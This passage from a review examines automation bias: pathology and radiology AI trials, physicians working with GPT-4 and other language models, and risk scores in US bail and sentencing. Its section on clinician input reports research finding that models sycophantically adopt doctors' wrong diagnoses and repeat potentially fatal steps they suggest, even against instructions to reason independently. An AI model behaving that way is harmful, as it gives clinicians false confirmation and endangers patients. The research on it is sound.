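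### A large gain in pathology

A more recent system produced a much better result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a crossover trial of software they had developed. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without the software, four weeks apart. Among other tasks, they decided whether tissue removed and frozen during surgery was cancerous, and where in the body a tumour had started. With the software, their accuracy rose from 83.2 to 91.7 per cent, with gains of 12.5 points for junior pathologists and 4.4 for senior ones. The median time per case fell from 95 seconds to 76, whereas CheXpert's predictions had slowed radiologists by about 4 per cent.

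The pathologists could have gained more from the software. It displayed a wrong diagnosis in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, so a person who copied every answer would have scored 97.7 per cent. In roughly 350 readings, a pathologist gave a wrong diagnosis when the software displayed the right one.

In the 120 readings where the software was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its answer 93 times. In 81 of those 93 readings, the same pathologist had also got the case wrong without the software, so only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong to match it. Some researchers would count all 93 as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainees in breast imaging, used that kind of definition.

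Guo and colleagues report those 12 as 0.2 per cent of all assisted readings, but the share is much larger among readings where the software was wrong and the pathologist would otherwise have been right. Their counts imply that unassisted pathologists got at most 39 of the 120 readings right, so the software's wrong answer replaced at least three in ten of those correct diagnoses. Harm was rare in this trial mainly because the software was rarely wrong when the pathologists were right. At a hospital whose slides caused the software to make more mistakes, harm could be considerably more common even if the pathologists were equally careful.

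The quality of the advice probably also explains much of the difference from the chest X-ray experiment. When software is right 98 per cent of the time, people can reject much of its advice and still improve. Radiologists had less to gain from CheXpert's uncertain predictions and more ways to go wrong in using them. The tasks and the standards for a correct answer also differed, so the comparison is rough.

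### What the experiments leave out

Participants may read old scans less carefully than they would a waiting patient's, because a mistake harms nobody. Agarwal and colleagues found little sign of this. Their participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients. The researchers also offered some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference to the effect of the software. This is some evidence against the idea that making people answer for their accuracy will correct poor use of advice, but missing a bonus is much less serious than facing a lawsuit or a bereaved family.

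Time pressure is harder to dismiss. Agarwal and colleagues set no explicit time limit, and their radiologists averaged nearly three minutes per patient. A radiologist whose hospital has raised her caseload may have far less time. Live examinations add pressure because the clinician has to produce the image while interpreting it. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no experiment has yet given sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, deliberately wrong suggestions as they work.

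Software errors and disease are also often more common in experiments than in practice. Dratsch and colleagues supplied wrong suggestions for 30 per cent of the mammograms in their main set, while the pathology software was wrong in about 2 per cent of readings. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, although nearly all women who attend screening are healthy. Frequent errors may make readers suspicious of the software, and an experiment would then understate how much they defer to it at work. But readers who expect to find cancer in half the cases may accept a false alarm that they would dismiss in an ordinary clinic.

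Little of this research follows people as they get used to a system. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether radiologists became better at using the predictions as they read more cases, because the experiment randomised the order of the conditions. A radiologist who uses the same head-CT program for a year might learn to distrust its flags along the falx. She might also stop looking closely at the scans it doesn't flag. An experiment that lasts a few weeks can't show which of these habits she will develop.

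## Experiments in which clinicians work with conversational models

Doctors can question a conversational model about its advice, but access to one made little difference to their scores in an early randomised trial. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Each of the 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent for those with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

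Physicians in the first group could have given better answers, but mostly didn't. One proposed explanation was that they lacked skill in prompting (wording instructions to a model). Nearly a third had never used generative AI before. Bokov and colleagues summarise a later trial on treatment decisions, in which GPT-4 did raise physicians' scores. However, physicians took longer when using it, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as they did with its help.

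### A model instructed to compare opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, kept the cases and scoring scheme from the 2024 trial but changed how physicians used the model. Using standing instructions rather than retraining, they told GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both.

Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, took part in small online sessions in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of two arms. In the AI-first arm, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and could read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second arm, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. They then pasted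 the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

The system could also produce a synthesis, a table that listed each candidate diagnosis, whether it came from the physician, the model or both, and the evidence for and against it. Physicians in the AI-second arm were meant to see the table straight after the model's analysis, while those in the AI-first arm could ask for it.

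Two physicians graded each answer out of 19 without knowing who or what had produced it. Plausible diagnoses earned up to 3 points, the evidence for and against them 12, the final diagnosis 2 and the next steps 2. The paper calls the result diagnostic accuracy, but a score of 85 per cent doesn't mean that physicians diagnosed 85 per cent of patients correctly.

| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
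| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians, AI-second | 82% |
| Physicians, AI-first | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

(The abstract gives 90 per cent for the model alone, which is close to its median score of 89.5.)

The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance, since the researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. The AI-first physicians did 8.9 per cent better than the AI-second physicians on the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps. But the model's answers to these cases were mostly good, so this result doesn't show that AI-first is the safer order. A fair test would also need cases that the model got wrong.

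Although the advice was mostly good, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of the 146 cases in the AI-second arm and rose in 52. The 75 per cent baseline comes from the same physicians' first answers, so their seven-point gain includes any improvement they would have made by looking at the case again without AI.

### Was the model a teammate?

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since the 2024 trial to tailoring the model for collaboration. Their evidence is weak because no group in their trial used an ordinary chatbot, and they are comparing two trials a year apart. Only 8 per cent of their participants were new to generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in the 2024 trial. A facilitator also showed everyone how to paste the whole case into the system, which would have solved much of the prompting problem without any collaboration.

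The trial's results also suggest that conversation and the synthesis mattered less than the title implies. The AI-first physicians did at least as well as the others, although they didn't have to open the synthesis. In the AI-second arm, 14 of the 43 physicians wrote nothing to the model beyond the text they were required to paste, yet all 14 changed their answers after reading its analysis. Much of the benefit may have come from reading a good list of diagnoses, as a doctor might in a reference work, except that this list was specific to the patient.

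The trial supports calling the model a collaborator in the functional sense, because its output helped to form the physicians' judgments in both arms. It doesn't show that physicians and the model together did better than the model alone. At least 95 per cent of physicians in each arm called the system a valuable collaborative experience, and some thanked it, but that doesn't prove it helped, because people can enjoy working with a system that adds nothing to their answers.

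In one exchange, a physician caught a mistake by the model. The model had claimed that a patient had a fever, and the physician objected that the case didn't say so. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The model agreed at once and thanked the physician, but a model that agrees this readily might also have accepted a mistaken objection.

### When the doctor's answer changes the model's

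Everett and colleagues had tried to keep the physician's and the model's opinions independent. An earlier version of their paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), quotes the model's standing instructions to complete its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". The facilitator noticed in the transcripts that the model didn't seem to be doing this, so the researchers compared 58 randomly chosen cases, half from each arm.

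In the AI-first arm, the model produced its list without seeing any physician's diagnoses. In just 3 per cent of comparisons, its list contained all three diagnoses that a physician in the other arm had given for the same case. When the model had seen the physician's diagnoses, the figure was 48 per cent. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24 to 52 per cent. A language model generates its answer from all the text it is given, and an instruction to ignore some of that text doesn't remove it from the input.

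Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this influence on a larger scale. They tested eight models, some on several settings (21 versions in all), on 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version received a case by itself, then with an expert's reasoning, and then with the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. The clinicians in the main experiment were simulated.

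The models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average after seeing the expert's reasoning. Some of that gain must be copying, because the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis. After seeing the misleading reasoning, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average, but the drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

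The misleading clinician also proposed next steps that could harm the patient, some of which expert raters considered potentially fatal. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11 per cent. A doctor who proposes a dangerous step may therefore see it repeated in what looks like the model's own plan.

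A model should be able to change its answer when a doctor disagrees, since she may have noticed something it missed, but it should do so more often when she is right. Lopez and colleagues tested this by arguing with the models, sometimes for the correct diagnosis and sometimes for a plausible wrong one. Their figures let us calculate how much a doctor learns when the model switches to her diagnosis.

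Suppose a doctor and the model disagree, and she thinks they are equally likely to be right. She argues her case, and the model switches to her diagnosis. To update her odds of being right, she should multiply them by the rate at which the model switches when the doctor is right, divided by the rate when the doctor is wrong. For GPT-4o, those rates are 100% and 97%, a ratio of about 1.03, so its agreement should barely change her confidence.

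| Model | Switched when the doctor was right | Switched when the doctor was wrong | Chance she is right after it switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26% | 6% | 81% |
| Qwen3 with extended reasoning | 12% | 7% | 64% |

(The last column is calculated from the unrounded rates, and assumes that real doctors' mistaken arguments are about as persuasive as the researchers'.)

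Extended reasoning, a setting that makes a model work through a problem for longer before answering, made GPT-5's agreement with a doctor better evidence that the diagnosis was right. But it also made GPT-5 keep a wrong diagnosis about three times in four when the doctor argued for the right one. Qwen3 with extended reasoning rarely changed its diagnosis, and its agreement was still weak evidence, so a model that rarely changes its answer isn't necessarily a good check on the doctor.

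This is a serious problem for Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, which lets a physician proceed when the system's diagnosis matches her own. If she typed her diagnosis into the conversation first, the system may partly be repeating it, in which case she would be counting the same evidence twice. A note in the patient's record that the AI system gave the same diagnosis could also mislead the next doctor.

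Correcting a model can also create new problems. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital and teaching cases to AI systems in stages and intervened at the first error. Telling the system only to reject its decision and reconsider fixed 25 per cent of the errors, while a correction with reasons fixed 74 per cent. But a new, potentially unsafe decision followed 30 per cent of the reasoned corrections, compared with 20 per cent of the bare rejections. A doctor who corrects one of a model's mistakes therefore still has to check the rest of its plan.

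### Good advice that physicians left out

The gap that Goh and colleagues had found persisted with a newer model. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents 100 cases built from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. In a randomised trial, 101 physicians each wrote management plans for six of these cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI systems.

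Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions as appropriate, uncertain or inappropriate, and software compared the plans with those ratings. The score combines precision (*P*), the share of a plan's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall (*R*), the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Both give more weight to actions that could prevent or cause severe harm.

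score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Under this formula, a hypothetical plan in which nearly everything is appropriate (*P* = 0.95) but half of what the patient needs is missing (*R* = 0.50) scores 0.66. If the physician adds the model's suggestions, including a few bad ones, *P* might fall to 0.90 and *R* rise to 0.75, which gives 0.82. A cautious plan that omits too much can therefore score lower than a fuller plan with some mistakes.

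Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but lower than many models alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and sending more messages wasn't associated with a better score. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians then left out.

Wu and colleagues calculated how the physicians' plans would have scored with all of GPT-5.4's recommendations added. The combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's. This is better evidence for collaboration than anything in the teammate trial, because it means the physicians had thought of useful things that the model missed. However, no physician wrote such a plan. The scoring also counts an action as missing if the plan only implies it, so some of the physicians' omissions may be follow-up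 they thought too obvious to write down.

Under-reliance in this trial could do real harm. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems without clinicians, omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the potentially severe errors. A doctor who watches only for bad suggestions won't notice what a plan lacks, and dismissing good suggestions adds more omissions.

Other trials give little reason to expect a physician to improve on the model's performance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled the existing studies and found that clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. epocrates reports that Emanuel and colleagues, writing in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, think AI alone will probably soon provide better care on five cognitive tasks than AI under a physician's control.

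These experiments can't establish that for whole consultations. Everett and colleagues point out that their written cases supplied the history, examination and test results, which a doctor normally has to gather. The cases therefore left out much of what a doctor contributes, and the model may perform better on them than it would with real patients.

### Which safeguards help?

Hospitals often propose training as the answer to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of physicians who had already learned about the limits of these models. NEJM Clinician reports that all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with clinically significant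 errors inserted. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the model, and the group given errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Patel, in a newsletter, puts the first group's score at 84.9 per cent and the second group's 14 points lower. If the errors affected only those who consulted the model, their scores fell by about 20 points on average. Patel attributes the loss to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI and differed in whether its advice contained errors. He also concludes that training doesn't solve the problem. The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training, but because all of them had taken the course, it can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

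Links to sources seem a more practical safeguard, because a doctor can check them while deciding. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested such links with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

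The physicians' judgments of the sources had a strong connection with what they did next:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | Adopted CORA's answer in 93 of 121 cases | Adopted it in 17 of 50 |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | Kept her own answer in 8 of 23 cases | Kept it in 23 of 25 |

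When a source seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues call attention to this danger, but the right-hand column also shows a problem when physicians found no supporting source. They rejected nearly all the wrong answers, along with 33 of the 50 right ones. Apparent support made physicians more willing to follow CORA, whether or not it was correct.

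The study doesn't prove that the links caused this, because nobody saw CORA's answers without them. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, a real article can be relevant to a patient's condition without supporting the answer beside it, and a busy doctor may not read far enough to find out.

In practice, doctors may not adopt a model's text so directly. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in clinics where a classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but such a test could easily miss a few wrongly changed diagnoses.

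Having physicians record an answer before they see the model's preserves a record of what they thought, but it doesn't stop them from abandoning it. The physicians in Chanda's study all did this, and they still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong. CORA had also answered without seeing theirs, so the two opinions were independent, but that didn't show the physicians which one to believe.

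In Everett's AI-second arm, the physician committed to an answer before reading the model's analysis, but the model received her answer along with the case, so only her opinion was independent. Lopez and colleagues recommend the reverse order for models that agree too easily. That keeps the model's answer independent, but the physician sees it before forming her own. Software could avoid both problems by sending the model only the case and hiding its answer until the physician has recorded hers.

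Displaying disagreements, as Everett's synthesis did, depends on that separation. If the model has already copied the doctor's diagnoses, the table shows fewer disagreements. In 10 per cent of the AI-second cases, the model also failed to produce the table. Since no group used the same system without a synthesis, the trial can't show how much the display helped.

Lopez and colleagues had more success when they added a single sentence in which the simulated doctor said she wasn't confident in her reasoning. With that sentence, the three models they tested listed the correct diagnosis about as often as when they saw the case alone, or more often, and they still benefited from expert reasoning. But GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous steps. A doctor who is confident but wrong has no reason to add such a sentence, so the software would have to add it.

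They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, the models then repeated 5 per cent of potentially fatal steps, down from 32 per cent. However, this method kept only about 73 per cent of the helpful steps, a considerable loss when most severe errors come from leaving something out.

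## Laboratory and field studies of risk scores in criminal courts

Researchers test a risk score by following released defendants and recording who misses court or gets arrested again. They often summarise the result as the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. Suppose three defendants who reoffended had scores of 5, 3 and 2, and four who didn't had scores of 4, 3, 1 and 1. Of the twelve possible pairs with one person from each group, the reoffender has the higher score in eight and ties in one, so the AUC is 8.5 divided by 12, or about 0.71.

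Real instruments do about that well. The figures of 0.64 to 0.73 given earlier for pretrial instruments are AUCs, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take from a 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues. Ignoring ties, a score with an AUC in that range puts a pair in the wrong order between 27 and 36 per cent of the time. For sentencing instruments, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

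The AUC is more informative than the share of correct predictions. If fewer than 5 per cent of defendants reoffended, a formula that predicted nobody would reoffend would be right more than 95 per cent of the time but useless. But the AUC measures only how well a score ranks people. A formula that halved everyone's true risk would have the same AUC as an accurate one, yet a judge who believed it would badly underestimate the danger. To find such errors, researchers have to check whether, for example, about 20 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 20 per cent reoffend. Few studies of these instruments report that check.

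The recorded outcome can be unreliable too. Rearrest depends partly on where the police patrol, and many crimes are never recorded. Missed hearings are recorded more clearly, but they still need interpreting. The Associated Press (2019) described a Wisconsin defendant who missed his 10 a.m. sentencing. The judge cancelled the arrest warrant after the defendant arrived that afternoon and blamed a scheduling mix-up.

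### Why it is hard to count a judge's mistakes

In the medical experiments, researchers could mark an answer wrong because they knew what the patient had. They can't check a judge's decision to jail someone in the same way, because they don't know how that person would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 reoffend, which is one in five. If the 40 she jailed would have reoffended at the same rate, eight would have done so and she jailed 32 people needlessly. But she may have jailed those 40 because of something the record leaves out, such as threats against a witness. Perhaps 30 of them would have reoffended, in which case she jailed only ten needlessly. The court's data would be the same either way, so a study that assumes jailed defendants resemble released ones would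 count 32 people jailed needlessly even if her extra information had kept the true number to ten.

Judges also consider more than risk. A judge may send an offender to prison because the crime was serious, even if she thinks he will never commit another, so it would be a mistake to count that sentence as a failed prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, reduced both problems. They studied bail judges who were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. The court had assigned cases at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Lenient judges therefore released some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the researchers could see what those people did after release.

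The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. They were especially likely to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor. In simulations, a machine-learning model that made the decisions itself could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. The simulations don't show what would happen if the same model advised judges who were free to ignore it.

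### Lay people with an adviser

Most laboratory studies of that question use members of the public, who read a short profile of a defendant and predict whether he will reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two such studies from 2019. Green and Chen found that people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who didn't, but much worse than the algorithm. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people who saw the advice changed their prediction in 7 per cent of cases.

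Both results suggest under-reliance, although people may have resisted the advice less than the 7 per cent figure implies, because they had no reason to change a prediction that already matched it. If they agreed with the algorithm from the start in 70 per cent of cases, for example, they changed their minds in almost a quarter of the rest.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation from a supposed AI system, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart that showed how biased the system was. The researchers invented both the recommendations and the charts, and made exactly half of the recommendations correct, so the advice was no better than chance.

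Accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent throughout. Participants agreed with the recommendation 59 per cent of the time without the chart and 57 per cent with it, a difference that could be chance. The recommendations were random, so participants who ignored them would have agreed with them only half the time. An agreement rate of 59 per cent would result if participants copied the advice in about 18 per cent of cases and decided for themselves in the others. The random advice therefore seems to have influenced some decisions, and warnings about bias did little to reduce that influence.

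Daish and colleagues' main claim is that the charts made decisions fairer. They measured the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates, and the average gap fell from 27 points to 17 and then 11 across the three conditions. But the number of decisions also rose, and chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples. An unbiased person who is right 60 per cent of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points over 8, 16 and 32 decisions. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect of the uneven numbers of decisions. Still, the observed gaps are close enough to those expected by chance to give good reason to doubt that the charts had much effect.

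None of these participants had to face a defendant, hear two lawyers argue or read about the case in a newspaper afterwards. They also saw only a few facts, all of them relevant. A judge has to pick the relevant facts out of police reports, victims' statements and whatever happens in the courtroom, so laboratory studies probably overstate how good unaided human judgment is.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

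The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School tested the PSA on real defendants in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting record only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors couldn't influence which number a case got.

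In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer might mention the defendant's job or family nearby, and the prosecutor might add details about the arrest. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. Their counts give the following picture:

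| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time. In these counts, 70 per cent is the rate of agreement for judges who didn't see it, and the rate for those who did is about 76 per cent. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Most of the agreement would have happened anyway, since judges' decisions and the formula both depend on things like a long record, so it is misleading to say that judges "followed" the PSA, which suggests that the recommendation caused their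 decisions.

PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing that shows how a small effect like this can arise. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail for the man who later arrived late for his sentencing, and the defence wanted a signature bond. The court commissioner called it a close call and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment."

To test whether the printout improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues considered two kinds of error. The judge could give a signature bond to someone who then reoffended, or set cash bail for someone who would not have reoffended on a signature bond. The second kind can't be observed because of the selective labels problem, so researchers can't calculate the judge's error rate, but random assignment lets them calculate how much the printout changed it.

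Because even and odd case numbers have nothing to do with risk, both groups should contain the same share of people who would reoffend on a signature bond. Call that share *p*. In each group, let *c* be the share given cash bail and *m* the share who got a signature bond and then reoffended. Both *c* and *m* appear in the court's records. The share of would-be reoffenders who got cash bail is *p* − *m*, so the share given cash bail needlessly is *c* − (*p* − *m*). Adding the two kinds of error gives

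error rate = *m* + *c* − (*p* − *m*) = *c* + 2*m* − *p*

Nobody knows *p*, but it is the same in both groups and disappears when one error rate is subtracted from the other:

change in error rate = change in *c* + 2 × (change in *m*)

In Imai and colleagues' preliminary counts, cash bail rose by 0.4 points when the judge saw the PSA, and the share of defendants who got a signature bond and then committed a new offence fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. The error rate fell by slightly less than 2 points, a change that chance could easily produce in a trial this size. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in the error rate for missed hearings, new offences or new violent offences. They found no significant change for men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants taken separately.

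The method assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the bail decision. That seems reasonable, because defendants would rarely know whether the judge had it. A harder problem is that a judge who sees the PSA in half her cases might start weighing the same factors in the other half, which would hide its effect. Imai and colleagues report evidence that the printout in one case didn't affect decisions in others, though it would be hard to detect a judge learning slowly over a year.

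### Would the formula have done better alone?

The formula recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge set it in about 25 per cent. The formula alone did not decide bail for any defendant in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the best and worst results it might have had. Even so, they conclude that it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, particularly on non-white defendants.

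Whether that makes the formula worse depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed hearings, the data favour the judge if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who then fails to appear. For violent offences, they favour the judge even if a needless cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad. The data did not clearly favour the formula at any ratio Ben-Michael and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 100.

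This result seems to contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, whose algorithm outperformed judges. But they used a more complex model and chose the cut-off for release to suit the comparison. In Dane County, a local framework turned the PSA's scores into recommendations, much as New Jersey's matrix does. Some of the unnecessary cash bail may therefore come from the framework's cut-offs, which a county could adjust without changing the formula.

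Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide the same cases from the PSA's inputs. It too was harsher than the judge, and it was less accurate. This is weak evidence about newer models, or about a model that could read the police officer's account.

All these figures come from interim data covering about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarised the final report for the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The full data are a better test of small effects, such as Imai and colleagues' tentative finding that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

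### Which overrides help, and whom

Judges who override the formula one time in four may be correcting its mistakes or adding their own. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review two American studies of who gains when judges depart from the advice.

Virginia introduced a risk instrument for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from its recommendations. Age, marriage and employment were associated with lighter sentences than the instrument recommended, while Black offenders received longer ones.

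Some of those departures may be defensible. A judge may think a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old, even if she knows that young people reoffend more often. She is then pursuing an aim that the instrument ignores, rather than making a bad prediction. Departures based on race can't be defended in this way. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation to divert low-risk offenders. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison, sentences were shorter, and reoffending rose slightly. The simulation assumes that people who went to prison would otherwise have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so it is open to the selective labels problem.

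The instrument's influence in Virginia also faded with time. Its influence should have grown if judges were increasingly agreeing with the scores automatically. Perhaps they saw too little benefit in the scores to keep using them, or went back to old habits once the reform was no longer new.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) compared 62 bail judges with an algorithm and found that a minority made better decisions when they overrode it. To find out why, the researchers used case reports to collect details the algorithm didn't have, such as aggravating circumstances and out-of-state addresses. The better judges were much less likely to release people when the report described aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct.

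So a judge can add something to a risk score, but only if she knows which parts of her extra information matter. With only 62 judges, this evidence is suggestive. It does count against a simple rule that judges should override scores more often, or less often, because the same rule would help in one courtroom and do harm in another.

### Reforms that change more than the score

Most field studies compare a court before and after it adopts an instrument, or compare courts that have one with courts that don't, without random assignment. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 such studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. At that ratio, if 40 per cent of people would have gone to jail without an instrument, about 30 per cent would with one. The odds ratio for reoffending was 0.85, which would lower a rate of 30 per cent to about 27. They rated the evidence as weak because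 more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Reforms are one likely source of that bias. A county that adopts a risk score often changes its bail policy as well, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* examined a reform after which courts released more defendants before trial. It found no evidence of a change in the share who made all their court dates or faced new charges. But most of the changes in release conditions happened before staff had completed the PSA report, so the scores could have had only a small effect on judges. The reform may well have been worthwhile, but its results are weak evidence of whether judges rely on scores.

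Another difficulty in studying Kentucky is that the whole state uses the PSA, according to Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), so there are no similar Kentucky courts without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues list Albright's 2019 paper on bail decisions there among studies that exploit cut-offs in a score or the gradual introduction of an instrument. Defendants just above a cut-off have almost the same records as those just below it but get a different label, so if bail decisions change abruptly at the cut-off, the label is probably the cause. Cut-off studies measure only how judges treat borderline defendants.

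### American judges and Spanish police

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance", and that the fading effect in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias in court. Their first conclusion fairly describes what researchers have found, but it does not rule out that judges over-rely on scores. Researchers measured automation bias in doctors by inserting wrong advice and counting how often doctors accepted it. Doing this to real defendants would be unethical, and without deliberate errors researchers can't easily tell which recommendations the judge should have rejected.

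The Dane County figures are consistent with a mild form of the problem. Seeing a recommendation for cash bail made the judge more likely to impose it, but her decisions as a whole did not become more accurate, so some of that shift may have been towards bad advice. The trial does rule out automatic agreement, at least in this county, because the judge rejected almost half the recommendations for cash bail.

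Spain seems to offer a contrast. Police there use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. They reportedly leave most of its computed risk levels unchanged, though this is unconfirmed. Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret, because officers might have chosen most of the same levels without VioGén. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation 70 per cent of the time when she hadn't seen it. And if the officer who enters the answers also confirms the result, she can change an answer to get the level she thinks is right, and no override will appear in the record.

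If the contrast is real, it may partly reflect the different roles of judges and police officers. A bail judge hears from two lawyers, and at least one of them usually has a reason to attack the recommendation, but an officer assessing a threat has nobody there to argue that the score is wrong. Judges are also used to giving reasons for their own decisions, while police officers work within protocols and a chain of command.

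Workload could also matter, but it is doubtful as the only explanation because bail hearings can be hurried too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite earlier research in which people's response to automated advice varied with how busy they were. An officer with several reports to process may accept a computed risk level because reconsidering it takes time.

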